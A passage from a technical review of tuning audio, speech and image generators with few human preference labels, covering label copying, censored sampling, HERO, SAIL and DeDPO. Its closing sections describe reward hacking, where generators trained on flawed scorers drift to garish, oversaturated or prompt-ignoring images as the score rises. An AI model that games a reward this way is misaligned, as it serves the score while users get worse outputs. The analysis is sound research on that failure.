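Distillation explains less of the weaker model's gain here. Pengi won 41% of the rounds, so it borrowed relatively few captions, and its final CIDEr score was higher than Qwen-Audio's starting score. In blind-style comparisons of captions from before and after tuning, people preferred the tuned captions 62.5% of the time for Pengi and 58.5% of the time for Qwen-Audio.

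The listeners tended to prefer longer captions, which makes these results harder to interpret. In one example, Pengi's caption changed from "People talk with cars driving by" to one that also mentioned drilling. Zhou and colleagues see this as a sign that the model now recognises more sounds. The model may also have learned that more detailed captions are preferred. Dividing by length doesn't prevent this, because it only equalises the reward per word. If listeners usually choose the longer caption, training still makes long captions more likely.

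Hegde, Mahfuz and colleagues (2025) used a different method in *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* but ran into the same problem. They trained a reward model on human choices, then applied reinforcement learning. Their captioning model learned to write longer captions for a higher reward, so they added a penalty for exceeding an expected length of 13.

Hegde and colleagues' results also suggest that a few hundred labels won't always be enough. On ordinary clips, people preferred the tuned model's captions only 43.6% of the time when it was trained on 1,178 pairs, and 48.0% of the time when it was trained on 2,422. On 250 difficult clips, people preferred its captions 53.9% of the time. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Hegde and colleagues tuned a much smaller captioning model and did not use contests between models.

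### Speech synthesis from 200 labels

For speech synthesis, Zhou and colleagues used two sizes of VoiceCraft, a model that reads text aloud in a voice copied from a short sample. Two listeners each made 100 choices between the small model, with 330 million parameters, and the large one, with 830 million. They chose the large model 163 times out of 200.

| Measure | Small model, before and after | Large model, before and after |
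|---|---|---|
| Word error rate (lower is better) | 17.9% → 8.0% | 2.7% → 2.5% |
| Predicted listener rating, out of 5 | 3.37 → 3.85 | 4.21 → 4.35 |
| Similarity to the target voice | 0.76 → 0.87 | 0.90 → 0.92 |

Speech-recognition software transcribes the generated speech, and the word error rate measures how much the transcript differs from the intended text. Much of the small model's improvement came from reducing the share of recordings with more than half the words wrong, from 10.4% to 3.1%.

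The small model had 37 wins and 163 losses, so balancing the two sets requires borrowing 126 wins from the large model. The large model therefore produced 77% of the positive examples the small model learned to imitate, before counting copies. A developer who already has the large model could have it read thousands of sentences and train the small model on the recordings, without any human listeners. The paper doesn't compare IPO with this cheaper alternative.

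The large model's gain is more interesting because that model had no better one to copy, but the evidence for the gain is weak. The two listeners who had provided the labels also compared the tuned models with the originals. They preferred the tuned small model in 43.5% of comparisons and the original in under 30%, with the rest ties. For the large model, the figures were 38% and 32%. If each listener judged all 100 test sentences, chance would produce a gap that size about one time in three.

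Software produces all three measures in the table, including the listener rating. Broukhim and colleagues found that word error rate agrees with human judgement in some studies but not in others. They describe one speech generator, Seed-TTS, whose error rate fell because it spoke slowly and pronounced words too carefully, which made it sound less natural. A fall in error rate from 17.9% to 8.0% clearly helps anyone trying to understand the speech, but a fall from 2.7% to 2.5% may not.

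### Does one label fit the whole beam?

Label copying depends on the candidates in a beam being about equally good. Zhou and colleagues tested this on SeamlessM4T's German translations, using four groups of 50 recordings with average BLEU scores between 28 and 41. The variance of the scores within each group was between 0.8 and 1.2, which they consider low enough to justify copying.

Other results on German recordings from FLEURS show how misleading BLEU can be here. *GenTranslate* prints a beam of five translations of a sentence about white smoke escaping from a plant. Their BLEU scores are 28.6, 12.2, 34.2, 19.2 and 31.7, a variance of about 68, but the translations are nearly synonymous. The lowest-scoring one differs from the first only in using "facility" instead of "plant", and most people would probably give both the same label. The example may not be typical, because *GenTranslate*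 uses it to show that a beam contains useful variety.

BLEU can thus vary widely when people see no difference and barely change when they see a big one, for example if one candidate leaves out the word "not". Low variance in BLEU is therefore only indirect evidence that a human preference carries over to the rest of the beam.

*RMBR* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2022) gives direct evidence that people have preferences within a beam, at least a large one. Three people ranked translations of 500 German sentences. A translation that a quality measure had picked from a beam of 30 won 28.1% of its comparisons, while the standard top candidate from a beam of 5 won 12.0%. Smaller beams offer less choice. Picking from 5 candidates raised the score on the same quality measure by about 2 points, compared with about 8 when picking from 30, so IPO's beams of 5 are safer for copying.

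A label can be copied to a different candidate from the same beam if that candidate would get the same result against the other model's answer. Suppose that the quality gap between the models' answers varies across recordings along a bell curve centred on zero, and that quality within a beam varies independently. About 85% of copied labels would be right if quality within a beam varied half as much as the gap, and 75% if it varied as much as the gap. Most errors would come from close contests, so a program could make fewer of them by copying labels only when the listener has a clear preference.

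Zhou and colleagues could have measured this accuracy with little extra labelling. For 100 recordings, they could have asked the listeners to judge a second pair of candidates, chosen at random from the two beams, and counted how often the same model won both times.

The assumption is shakier for speech synthesis, where the team used five recordings with different random seeds instead of a beam. *VoiceCraft* (2024) reports that its model occasionally produces long silences and scratching sounds, so its developers generate several recordings and keep the shorter ones. *Speak, Edit, Repeat* (2025) also generated five recordings per sentence with VoiceCraft and kept the shortest. If a listener likes a clean recording and the program copies that label to one with a long silence, the model learns to produce silences. The small model improved anyway, but the team did not test it without copied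 labels, so we can't tell whether copying helped.

### How far a few listeners can go

Four hundred labels is far fewer than the 50,000 or so preference pairs that Broukhim and colleagues suggest as a critical threshold for audio. Their figure comes from SpeechAlign, where 250,000 pairs worked no better than 50,000. That result shows that more pairs may be unnecessary, but not that fewer would fail. SpeechAlign also constructed its pairs automatically, so they required no human labels.

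A bigger concern is how few people supplied the labels. One person judged each language, and two people each judged the captions and the speech. The paper doesn't report how often listeners agreed. Agreement can be low in audio. Broukhim and colleagues cite 60% for generated music, compared with 75% for text summaries. A model trained on one or two people's choices may learn their habits, as the preference for long captions shows, and copying spreads each habit to four more outputs.

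Their review searched for papers in March 2025, just before IPO was published, so it doesn't assess IPO. Of the roughly 500 papers it examined, only 30 applied preference learning to audio, and half of those were about recognising emotions. With so little research in this area, a few hundred labels can still reveal problems that developers of image generators would have fixed long ago.

### Why copying labels is riskier for images

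The contest would work for images without changes, but label copying would not, because diffusion models have no beam search. The nearest equivalent is to generate several images from different starting noise, and these images differ from each other far more than five versions of a sentence do.

*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) measured the effect of the random seed, which sets the starting noise, by generating images with 1,024 seeds. With Stable Diffusion 2.0, the best seed had an FID of 21.60 and the worst 31.97. The seed also affected the position and size of objects, and some seeds tended to produce grey images or borders regardless of the prompt. Seeds that did well on HPSv2 also tended to do well on a second set of prompts.

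Suppose a user asks for five trees, and a person picks model A's image because it has five while model B's has four. Another image from A may have six trees, and another from B may have five. Copying the label to this second pair would train A towards a wrong image and B away from a correct one. A developer could check each extra image with a machine judge before copying the label, but the label would then depend on the judge's accuracy as well as the person's choice.

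## Extending and correcting a small set of human labels

A developer can get more out of a small number of human labels by copying them to similar outputs or by collecting them on images the generator has just made. The developer can also use the tuned generator to label new pairs, or use the human labels to correct a machine judge's errors.

### Removing a fault with minutes of feedback

Some generators make mostly good images but occasionally add a watermark or stray text. In *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback* (2023), Yoon, Myoung and colleagues removed such faults without retraining the generator. A person marks some generated images as acceptable or unacceptable, and a small reward model learns to estimate r, the probability that an image is acceptable. The aim is to change how often each image appears:

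new probability of an image ∝ old probability × r(image)

To get close to this, the sampler adjusts the noise prediction at every denoising step:

adjusted noise = predicted noise − w × b × gradient of log r

Here b is the amount of noise in the current image, and the gradient points towards changes that would make the image more acceptable. The sampler subtracts noise, so the adjustment moves the image in that direction. The constant w sets the strength of the adjustment, ranging from 1 for simple digits to 4 for Stable Diffusion.

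When a fault is rare, the annotator has to look through many good images to find a few bad ones. Yoon and colleagues therefore train five reward models, each on all the bad images and a different random selection of good ones. They multiply the five outputs, so one low score is enough to steer the sampler away from an image. When a fault is common, they collect labels in rounds, so the annotator sees the bad images that the sampler still produces.

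| Generator and fault | Labels | Time | Faulty images, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits: sevens with a crossbar | About 100 | Under 2 minutes | 11.9% → 0.42% |
| Churches: watermarks | 30 bad images, plus good ones | About 3 minutes | 11.4% → 0.76% |
| Tench, a fish: faces of the anglers | 30 bad and 30 good images | Up to 3 minutes | 68.6% → 1.0% |
| Bedrooms: visibly broken images | About 900 | About 15 minutes | 12.6% → 1.36% |
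| Stable Diffusion 1.4, "A photo of a human": embedded text | About 600 | Up to 5 minutes | 23.7% → 1.24% |

A simpler alternative is to generate images as usual and discard those with a low r. For the fish, this discarded over 70% of the images, and 32.0% of those kept still contained faces. Steering generation with a reward model trained on the same first round of labels reduced that share to 17.8%.

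These very small label budgets suit the tasks because each fault is easy to recognise and the generator could already produce images without it. The method can't teach a generator anything new or make its good images better. The researchers did the labelling themselves, and they needed thousands more labels to check the results. They judged the variety of the remaining images only by eye.

In *Censored Sampling for Topology Design*, Kim, Park and Kim (2025) applied the method to a diffusion model that designs load-bearing parts. Some of the model's designs don't connect to their supports, and others contain loose pieces of material. The team often used fewer than 100 labels and usually collected more than 20 in a session of under two minutes.

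On 100 load cases with three designs each, the share of designs with a faulty connection fell from 48.3% to 31.3% after one round of feedback and to 28.7% after two. The second drop is well within the noise. The share with loose material rose slightly to 7.3% after the first round, then fell to 4.7% after the second. Whether a part connects to its supports depends on where the supports are, so this fault is probably harder than a watermark to learn from a few dozen examples.

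### HERO: tuning a generator while a person watches

Censored sampling needs the reward model every time someone generates an image. Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *HERO*, use live feedback to tune the generator itself. Their method works on one prompt at a time:

1. The generator makes 64 images for the prompt.
2. A person marks the good ones and picks the best.
3. A small network learns to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that good images end up more similar to the best one than bad images do.
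4. Each image's similarity to the best one becomes its reward, and reinforcement learning tunes the generator.
5. The next batch starts from noise close to the starting noise of the good images, with half of the batch close to that of the best.

The third step turns yes-or-no labels into graded rewards, so that a nearly perfect image counts for more than a barely acceptable one. On a prompt about a narcissus flower, the tuned generator succeeded 91% of the time with graded rewards and 78% with yes-or-no rewards.

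Eight rounds give 512 labels. The table shows how often Stable Diffusion 1.5 met the requirements of four prompts. DreamBooth fine-tunes the generator on a few chosen images, here the four that the evaluator liked best. The results in the PickScore column come from reinforcement learning with PickScore as the reward, run for 50 rounds instead of eight.

| Prompt | Untuned | Prompt rewritten by GPT-4 | DreamBooth | PickScore as reward | HERO |
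|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blue rose in a vase | 35% | 48% | 48% | 71% | 81% |
| A black cat inside a cardboard box | 42% | 37% | 45% | 56% | 75% |
| A narcissus and its reflection in water | 41% | 28% | 85% | 62% | 91% |
| Mountains seen from a train window | 41% | 94% | 92% | 38% | 99.5% |

For the train window, rewriting the prompt did almost as well as HERO and required no labels. Training on PickScore made the result slightly worse than no training. Hiranaka and colleagues suspect that PickScore learned people's usual preference for a landscape without a window in front of it. A general reward model can work against an unusual request even if it predicts average taste well.

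On the prompt "1 hand", HERO also raised the share of normal-looking hands from 11.9% to 34.2% with 1,152 labels, though about two-thirds were still deformed. D3PO, an earlier method that applies DPO to live feedback, reached a similar 33.3% but used about 5,000 labels.

Three people each tuned their own models for the four prompts in the table, then judged 64 images from every method except the PickScore version, so they were judging the success of models they had trained themselves. HERO's test images also started from noise close to that of approved images, so the success rates reflect the chosen noise as well as the tuned generator. HERO's images were slightly less varied than the untuned model's.

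Some of what a model learns carries over to related prompts. One evaluator preferred snowy mountains and another preferred green ones, and the model tuned for each evaluator still reflected that preference when the prompt changed to a hiker on a hill. Tuning a model to avoid nudity on a single prompt raised the share of safe images on 14 other prompts from 57.5% to 87.0%.

But most prompts have little in common. At 512 labels each, 100 unrelated prompts would need 51,200 labels. The evaluator also has to wait while the generator trains between rounds. On the hand task, training on only the last 5 of the 20 denoising steps shortened each wait from about ten minutes to two and a half.

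### The reward hidden in a tuned generator

Improving a generator on all prompts requires labels for many more pairs than people can judge. SAIL, a method by He and colleagues, gets these labels from the generator itself, which Diffusion-DPO turns into a reward model as a by-product.

The Bradley-Terry loss depends on the difference between two rewards, r(w) − r(l). In the Diffusion-DPO loss, −β × [ (E(w) − R(w)) − (E(l) − R(l)) ] takes the place of that difference, where E and R are again the denoising errors of the tuned and reference models. The two losses are the same if the reward of an image is:

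r(image) = −β × ( E(image) − R(image) )

This is DPO's implied reward for one denoising step. The log-probability of a step is a constant minus a multiple of the squared denoising error, so the log of the probability ratio is a multiple of the difference between the two models' squared errors.

An image therefore gets a high reward if the tuned model denoises it better than the original model does. Suppose β is 5,000, and tuning has lowered the error by 0.0003 on image A and by 0.0001 on image B. Their rewards are 1.5 and 0.5, and the probability that A is better is σ(1), or 0.73.

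The errors depend on the amount of noise added and on the noise itself, so SAIL averages over ten random draws for each image. Ranking eight images takes 160 network passes (8 images × 10 draws × 2 models). Generating those images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes 400 denoising steps, so labeling them adds relatively little computation.

Before tuning, the two models are identical, so the implicit reward is zero for every image. The generator needs some human labels before it can produce its own, because the reward differs from zero only as a result of training on them.

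### SAIL: three rounds of self-labelling

SAIL starts with 50,000 human-labelled pairs, drawn at random from Pick-a-Pic v2, and tunes the generator on them with Diffusion-DPO. It then repeats these steps:

1. Generate eight images for each of 10,000 to 20,000 new prompts.
2. Score the images with the implicit reward and pair the best with the worst.
3. Mix the new pairs with pairs from the human seed set.
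4. Tune the generator on the mixture with Diffusion-DPO, using the current generator as the reference model.

The paper gives a mix ratio of 0.25, but its formula and description do not make clear whether the human or the generated pairs are the smaller share.

He and colleagues compared each round with Diffusion-DPO trained on about 0.8 million human-labelled pairs. The scores below are for 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts.

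| Generator | Training | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 20.62 | −0.013 | 5.38 | 26.21 |
| | Diffusion-DPO, 0.8 million pairs | 21.07 | 0.206 | 5.48 | 26.57 |
| | SAIL, seed pairs only | 20.80 | 0.072 | 5.42 | 26.38 |
| | SAIL, round 1 | 20.89 | 0.114 | 5.46 | 26.49 |
| | SAIL, round 2 | 20.95 | 0.173 | 5.47 | 26.65 |
| | SAIL, round 3 | 21.00 | 0.233 | 5.49 | 26.75 |
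| SDXL | None | 22.13 | 0.689 | 6.04 | 26.80 |
| | Diffusion-DPO, 0.8 million pairs | 22.59 | 0.934 | 6.02 | 27.27 |
| | SAIL, seed pairs only | 22.40 | 0.871 | 6.04 | 27.08 |
| | SAIL, round 1 | 22.53 | 0.936 | 6.08 | 27.21 |
| | SAIL, round 2 | 22.51 | 0.984 | 6.16 | 27.32 |

By its last round, SAIL scored higher than Diffusion-DPO on ImageReward, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score, and slightly lower on PickScore, for both generators. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the seed pairs alone produced about 40% of Diffusion-DPO's gain in PickScore and ImageReward, and self-labelling added the rest of SAIL's gain. All of these results are automatic scores, with no human raters.

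In the seed experiment, a random 50,000 pairs did clearly worse than the full dataset, whereas the 50,000 that Singh and colleagues selected by quality did better than the full dataset. The two projects trained their models separately, but the contrast suggests that the selection mattered, not just the smaller number of pairs.

### Do the extra rounds replace human labels?

Like GAN-RM, SAIL has an advantage over the Diffusion-DPO baseline because it trains on fresh images from the current generator. He and colleagues ran a second experiment that helps show how much this matters, starting from the model trained on all 0.8 million pairs and adding two rounds of self-labelling. ImageReward rose from 0.206 to 0.430 and PickScore from 21.07 to 21.27.

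With the smaller seed set, two rounds reached only 0.173 and 20.95. The additional human labels therefore still made a large difference when both versions used self-labelling, though the second experiment took its new prompts from another dataset. SAIL can match an older training method with 6% of the labels, but it would have performed better with the other 94% as well.

A set of 50,000 labels is small only in comparison with larger sets. At five cents each, the labels would cost $2,500, and at six seconds each they would take about 83 hours. HERO used 512 labels per prompt, and the speech translation experiments of Zhou and colleagues used at most 400 per language.

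Self-labelling also stops helping after a few rounds. On PartiPrompts, a separate set of 1,632 prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 improved up to the third round. In the fourth, ImageReward fell from 0.320 to 0.307 and PickScore from 21.62 to 21.61, while HPSv2 and the aesthetic score rose slightly.

The human pairs in the mixture help keep the process stable, because a generator trained only on its own labels tends to become more confident in them whether or not they are correct. Without the human pairs, PickScore fell to 20.86 in the second round. Images from different starting noise began to look alike, and the implicit reward became less accurate while the generator's confidence in its own labels rose above 90%.

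The choice of pairs within each group of eight mattered less. In the first round, pairing the best image with the worst raised ImageReward to 0.114, compared with 0.106 for pairing two random images. Both methods used the implicit reward to label the pairs. Choosing the pairs with an aesthetic model instead raised the aesthetic score more, to 5.53, but HPSv2 fell slightly below its level after seed training.

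### Keeping the human labels that seem reliable

SAIL treats all its seed labels as correct, although each one combines judgments of several qualities into a single vote. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning from Noisy Preferences* that such votes give Diffusion-DPO conflicting training signals, because the vote may depend on beauty in one pair and accuracy in the next.

*Learning from Noisy Preferences* (2026) introduces Semi-DPO, which keeps the human label only where several reward models agree on the pair. It treats the other pairs as unlabelled and pseudo-labels them with the partly trained generator. According to the project page, these pseudo-labels depend on the denoising step. A pair could then teach the generator to follow one image's layout in the early steps and the other's texture in the later ones.

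Semi-DPO uses reward models trained on large human datasets to choose the reliable pairs before training, though Liu and colleagues describe the method as needing no further human annotation and no explicit reward models during training. It therefore cleans up an existing collection of labels, and a developer in a medium without reward models couldn't use it in this form. For language models, *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human-labelled pairs with a large unlabelled pool, using a reward threshold to assign the pseudo-labels.

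### Measuring a machine judge's error and subtracting it

Pham and colleagues use a small number of human labels to estimate and remove a machine judge's bias. Their method, DeDPO, applies debiased estimation, a family of statistical methods for incomplete data.

The idea is easiest to see with a percentage. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 200 pairs each contain a photorealistic image and a stylised one. People always prefer the photorealistic image, but the machine judge picks it in only 15% of the pairs. The developer doesn't know this and asks people to label a random 50 of the 200. They choose the photorealistic image all 50 times, while the machine chooses it in about 15% of the same 50. The estimate for all 200 pairs is then:

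15% + (100% − 15%) = 100%

The machine's figure covers every pair, and the human labels show how far off it is. DeDPO does the same with the training loss:

loss = average over all pairs of L(machine label) + average over human-labelled pairs of [ L(human label) − L(machine label) ]

L is the Diffusion-DPO loss for a pair with the given label. If the developer chose the human-labelled pairs at random, the average machine-label loss on them has the same expected value as the average on all pairs. The two machine terms therefore cancel in expectation, leaving the average of L(human label). This makes the combined loss unbiased, meaning that its average over random choices of pairs to label equals the loss the developer would get if people had labelled every pair.

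This holds however bad the machine's labels are. A good judge still helps, because when its labels are close to the human ones, the correction is small and varies little with the choice of pairs. If every machine label matched the human label, the correction would be zero and the method would be the same as training on a fully human-labelled pool.

It matters that the pairs humans label are chosen at random, because if annotators skip the difficult ones, the correction reflects only the judge's errors on easy pairs. A developer can choose some kinds of pair more often, such as those on which the judge is unsure, but then has to weight each human label by the inverse of its pair's probability of being chosen.

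### A target of −2.1

The corrected loss has three terms, but they reduce to one. For a single pair, the loss is a cross-entropy:

L = −t × log P − (1 − t) × log(1 − P)

P is the probability, implied by the generator's denoising errors, that the second image is better. The target t is normally 1 if the label favours the second image and 0 if it favours the first. A machine judge can also give a value in between. Since L is a straight-line function of t, adding and subtracting losses for the same pair is the same as adding and subtracting targets. This gives a simple rule:

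- For a pair with only a machine label, the target is the machine label.
- For a pair with a human label, the target is machine label + (N / n) × (human label − machine label).

N is the total number of pairs and n the number with human labels. Suppose the machine label is 0.7, the human label is 0, and people labelled one pair in four. The target is:

0.7 + 4 × (0 − 0.7) = −2.1

A target of −2.1 is not a probability, but it makes sense as part of an average. For every such pair there are, on average, three similar ones that nobody checked, and their targets are still 0.7. The average of the four is:

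(0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7 − 2.1) / 4 = 0

That is the label a person would have given. If the person had agreed with the machine and chosen 1, the target would have been 1.9 and the four would have averaged 1.

Each pair pushes the generator with a strength equal to the difference between P and the pair's target. P starts at 0.5 and the human-labelled pair has a target of −2.1, so its push has a strength of 2.6, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary human label of 0. The push never stops, because P can't go below 0 and so never reaches the target. Only the opposing push from similar unchecked pairs balances it.

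An annotator's accidental click therefore does more damage in DeDPO than in ordinary training. Such errors can average out over many labels, but a small human set has few. The correction also moves the generator towards whatever the annotators chose, so any bias they share remains.

In the experiments, each training batch contained equal numbers of pairs with and without human labels, whatever their shares of the pool. This made the multiplier 2 instead of 4, and the target in the example −0.7. The result is the same on average, because a pair with a human label appeared three times as often as one without. With only 100 human labels among 5,000 pairs, it would appear 49 times as often.

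### What 1,250 human labels achieved

For their main test, Pham and colleagues took 5,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2, kept the human labels on 1,250, and had Qwen2.5-VL label the other 3,750. "Mixed" in the table means ordinary Diffusion-DPO that treats both kinds of label as equally trustworthy. The scores are averages over 15 random seeds.

| Labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5: PickScore / HPSv3 | SDXL: PickScore / HPSv3 |
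|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 / 4.99 | 22.57 / 6.53 |
| 1,250 human + 3,750 machine, mixed | 21.71 / 5.07 | 22.61 / 6.71 |
| 1,250 human + 3,750 machine, corrected (DeDPO) | 21.91 / 5.19 | 22.83 / 6.99 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 / 5.15 | 22.84 / 7.01 |

On these two scores, DeDPO did about as well as training on 5,000 human labels. Simply mixing in the machine labels helped much less and slightly lowered the PickScore of Stable Diffusion 1.5. A third measure is the share of prompts on which each model had the highest ImageReward score among the five compared, which included an ordinary fine-tuned model. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, this share was 19.4% with mixed labels, 22.4% with DeDPO and 26.9% with 5,000 human labels, so DeDPO closed only about 40% of the gap between mixed and human labels.

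PickScore had also selected the 5,000 training pairs, which might have favoured one method, so the team repeated the comparison with 5,000 random pairs. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DeDPO and full human labelling both reached a PickScore of 21.75, compared with 21.69 for mixed labels. The share of prompts with the highest ImageReward score rose from 23.1% with mixed labels to 28.7% with DeDPO, close to the 29.1% for human labels alone. DeDPO also did better than mixed labels on PixArt-Σ, which has a different architecture.

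The gains were much smaller on HPDv2, where Qwen2.5-VL's labels agree more closely with people's. DeDPO raised PickScore by only 0.02 to 0.03 over mixed labels, about as much as the scores vary between seeds. The formula predicts this, since a more accurate judge leaves fewer errors to correct.

The benefit was smaller in human judgments than in the automatic scores. The blind test that compared mixed labels with human ones also included DeDPO and used roughly 800 image pairs per comparison. The table leaves out ties.

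| Comparison | Visual quality | General preference | Following the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeDPO's win rate against mixed labels | 57.3% | 54.1% | 53.4% |
| 5,000 human labels' win rate against DeDPO | 53.7% | 54.0% | 51.0% |

DeDPO's lead over mixed labels is statistically significant for visual quality and barely so for general preference, but not for following the prompt. In general preference, DeDPO led mixed labels by about as much as full human labelling led DeDPO, so the correction closed about half of the gap between mixed labels and full human labelling. That estimate is rough because each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points. Measured by PickScore, the correction appears to have closed the whole gap.

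The method also saved little money in this experiment. At five cents per comparison, 3,750 human labels cost $187.50, and few developers would accept even a slightly worse generator to save that. The method would be more useful where each judgement requires an expert or several minutes of watching video, but Pham and colleagues tested it only on images.

### When the machine-labelled pool grows

Pham and colleagues kept the 1,250 human labels and added up to 98,800 machine-labelled pairs on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but PickScore improved only up to a point. With mixed labels, it peaked at 8,800 machine-labelled pairs and then dropped noticeably. With DeDPO, it rose slightly up to 38,800 and was lower at 98,800, though the drop was smaller than with mixed labels.

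Machine bias can't explain all of this, because a model trained only on human labels also got worse as its dataset grew. The team had ranked the pairs with PickScore and added them in that order, so the larger datasets included weaker pairs. This fits the earlier evidence that close and ambiguous pairs hurt Diffusion-DPO.

The order also meant that the human labels were no longer a random sample of the pool, which they must be for the correction to be unbiased. All 1,250 came from the 5,000 highest-ranked pairs, so they can't show whether Qwen2.5-VL makes different mistakes on ambiguous pairs. A fairer test would spread the 1,250 labels at random over the whole enlarged pool.

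A fixed number of human labels limits how much bias the correction can remove. A bias that affects one pair in a hundred would show up in only 12 or 13 of 1,250 human-labelled pairs, too few to measure it well. Pham and colleagues prove that if the share of human labels is fixed, the error of the learned preferences shrinks in inverse proportion to the total number of pairs, including those with machine labels. The constant in their bound grows with the square of N / n, the ratio of total pairs to human-labelled pairs, so if the human set stays the same size, the bound gets weaker as the pool grows.

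Pham and colleagues also reduced the human set to as few as 100 labels out of 5,000. DeDPO scored higher than mixed labels at every size tested, and its lead grew with the number of human labels. With very few labels, the correction is a noisy estimate, and the team says it can't guarantee that the correction will never do harm. They also expect it to help less when a judge's mistakes follow no pattern, because correcting one pair then gives little information about the next.

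### Why a generator can't easily correct itself

Combining DeDPO with self-labelling would let a developer work without a machine judge or many human labels. The difficulty is double-dipping, which here means using the same human labels to train the labeller and to correct it.

Suppose the generator has trained on the pair from the example above, to which a person gave a label of 0. It may now predict 0.05 for that pair while still predicting 0.7 for three similar pairs without human labels. The corrected target is:

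0.05 + 4 × (0 − 0.05) = −0.15

The average of the four targets is now (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.15) / 4, or 0.49, where a person would have said 0. The generator looks accurate on the human-labelled pairs because it was trained on their labels, so the correction almost disappears while its errors on the other pairs remain.

The results fit this explanation. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the correction raised PickScore from 21.71 to 21.91 with labels from Qwen2.5-VL, but only from 21.79 to 21.84 with the generator's own labels. Self-labelling gave the best score without the correction but gained the least from it. However, Pham and colleagues report that the generator's labels agreed with people's on 95% of the pairs by the end of training. If so, there was less to correct, which could also explain the smaller gain, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

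CLIP's labels matched people's only half the time, but it had not been trained on these human labels, and with the correction it came close to the result for Qwen2.5-VL. For this method, an inaccurate model that was not trained on the human labels can be nearly as useful as an accurate one.

A developer could split the human labels to avoid using the same ones to both train and test the generator. In SAIL, for example, 40,000 of the 50,000 seed pairs could train the generator's implicit reward, and the other 10,000 could measure its errors. Those 10,000 would have to stay out of the training mixture until the generator had finished labelling, because they would not be a fair test once it had trained on them. They would also need to resemble the images being labelled. SAIL's seed pairs come from older generators, while its new pairs come from the model in training, so some of the 10,000 labels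 would have to be new human judgements of the model's own images.

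## Whether the training signal survives optimisation

Correcting labels makes a scorer more accurate on existing images, but tuning a generator to maximise the score changes the images it produces. The scorer can then fail, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, including images the scorer overrates.

Suppose a scorer judges quality correctly except for a slight bias towards saturated colour:

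score = quality + 0.3 × saturation

Both quantities are measured in standard deviations across existing images, so 0 is average. If they are unrelated and follow bell curves, the scorer ranks about 91% of random pairs correctly, which would be excellent for a reward model.

A generator then trains on this score. One version makes good images with a quality of 1 and a saturation of 1, for a score of 1.3. Another makes garish images with a quality of −1 and a saturation of 8, for a score of 1.4. Training favours the garish version. No annotator compared images that garish, so the labels don't correct the scorer there.

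### The reward rises while quality falls

Ban and colleagues tuned FLUX.2-dev on a preference reward alone and compared versions saved during training with the untuned model. The reward kept rising, but quality soon stopped improving and then fell. The table shows the best saved version from each run, and from similar runs on Ideogram-4 that also used a reward for correctly rendered text.

| Generator and preference reward | Win rate against untuned model, Gemini | Win rate, GPT-5.4 |
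|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev, Arena reward model | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| FLUX.2-dev, PickScore | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| Ideogram-4, Arena reward model | 26.6% | 28.5% |
| Ideogram-4, PickScore | 33.4% | 40.3% |

The Arena reward model was trained on about 5 million human votes, far more than PickScore was, yet it did worse on Ideogram-4 according to both judges. More votes average out random errors, but they don't help much with images unlike any that people voted on.

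Tuning mainly damaged FLUX.2-dev's prompt following. Both runs fell below 50% on this measure and kept falling, while the Arena version's images stayed at least as attractive as the untuned model's. A single vote reflects both beauty and accuracy, so a generator can make up for a missing object with a more attractive image.

AI judges produced all these win rates, but human raters have found the same problem. In the study by Mao and colleagues, raters judged Stable Diffusion 3's image quality to be worse after it was tuned on PickScore with Flow-GRPO. When it was tuned to render readable text, they judged both quality and aesthetics to be worse.

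### Each reward leaves its own marks

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tuned the same generator, Janus-Pro, on different rewards. Tuning on HPS, a preference score, oversaturated the colours and made the generator worse at including the right objects. Tuning on an object detector, or on a vision-language model that checks whether the image matches the prompt, produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier results, but the images still looked oversaturated.

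Distorted objects and duplicated limbs appeared whichever reward the generator was trained on. To find out why, the team collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with a visible fault of this kind. The clean image scored higher in 53% of pairs with HPS, 42% with an aesthetic score, and 68% with ImageReward, the best of the existing scorers. Such scores therefore provide little training signal for avoiding these faults.

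The damage also depends on how good the generator already is. On WISE, a benchmark judged by GPT-4o, HPS training raised the realism score of the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro from 0.36 to 0.45, because the weaker model could still learn a lot from a flawed reward, but it lowered the 7-billion-parameter version's score from 0.55 to 0.47.

The GRPO survey by Liu and colleagues considers visual reward models more prone to hacking than text reward models. *SHIFT* (2026) calls the risk especially severe for video, where outputs are large and feedback is sparse. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) reports that video generators tuned on custom reward models can adopt a visual style the prompt didn't request.

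### A penalty for leaving the original model

The usual remedy is the KL penalty, which subtracts β times the distance from the reference model. Under the ideal solution to that objective, two images A and B appear in this ratio:

p(A) / p(B) = reference p(A) / reference p(B) × e^((score of A − score of B) / β)

Suppose the untuned model produces the garish image 1,000 times less often than the good one, but the garish image scores 0.1 higher. With β at 0.05, the last factor is e², or about 7.4, so the garish image is still 135 times rarer. With β at 0.01, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the garish image becomes 22 times more common than the good one.

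A small change in β can therefore determine whether the penalty works and how much of the gain remains. On Stable Diffusion 3, Mao and colleagues found that a KL penalty cut the PickScore gain of Flow-GRPO from 1.12 points to 0.14. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports gains on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium of 1.07 without the penalty and 0.97 with it.

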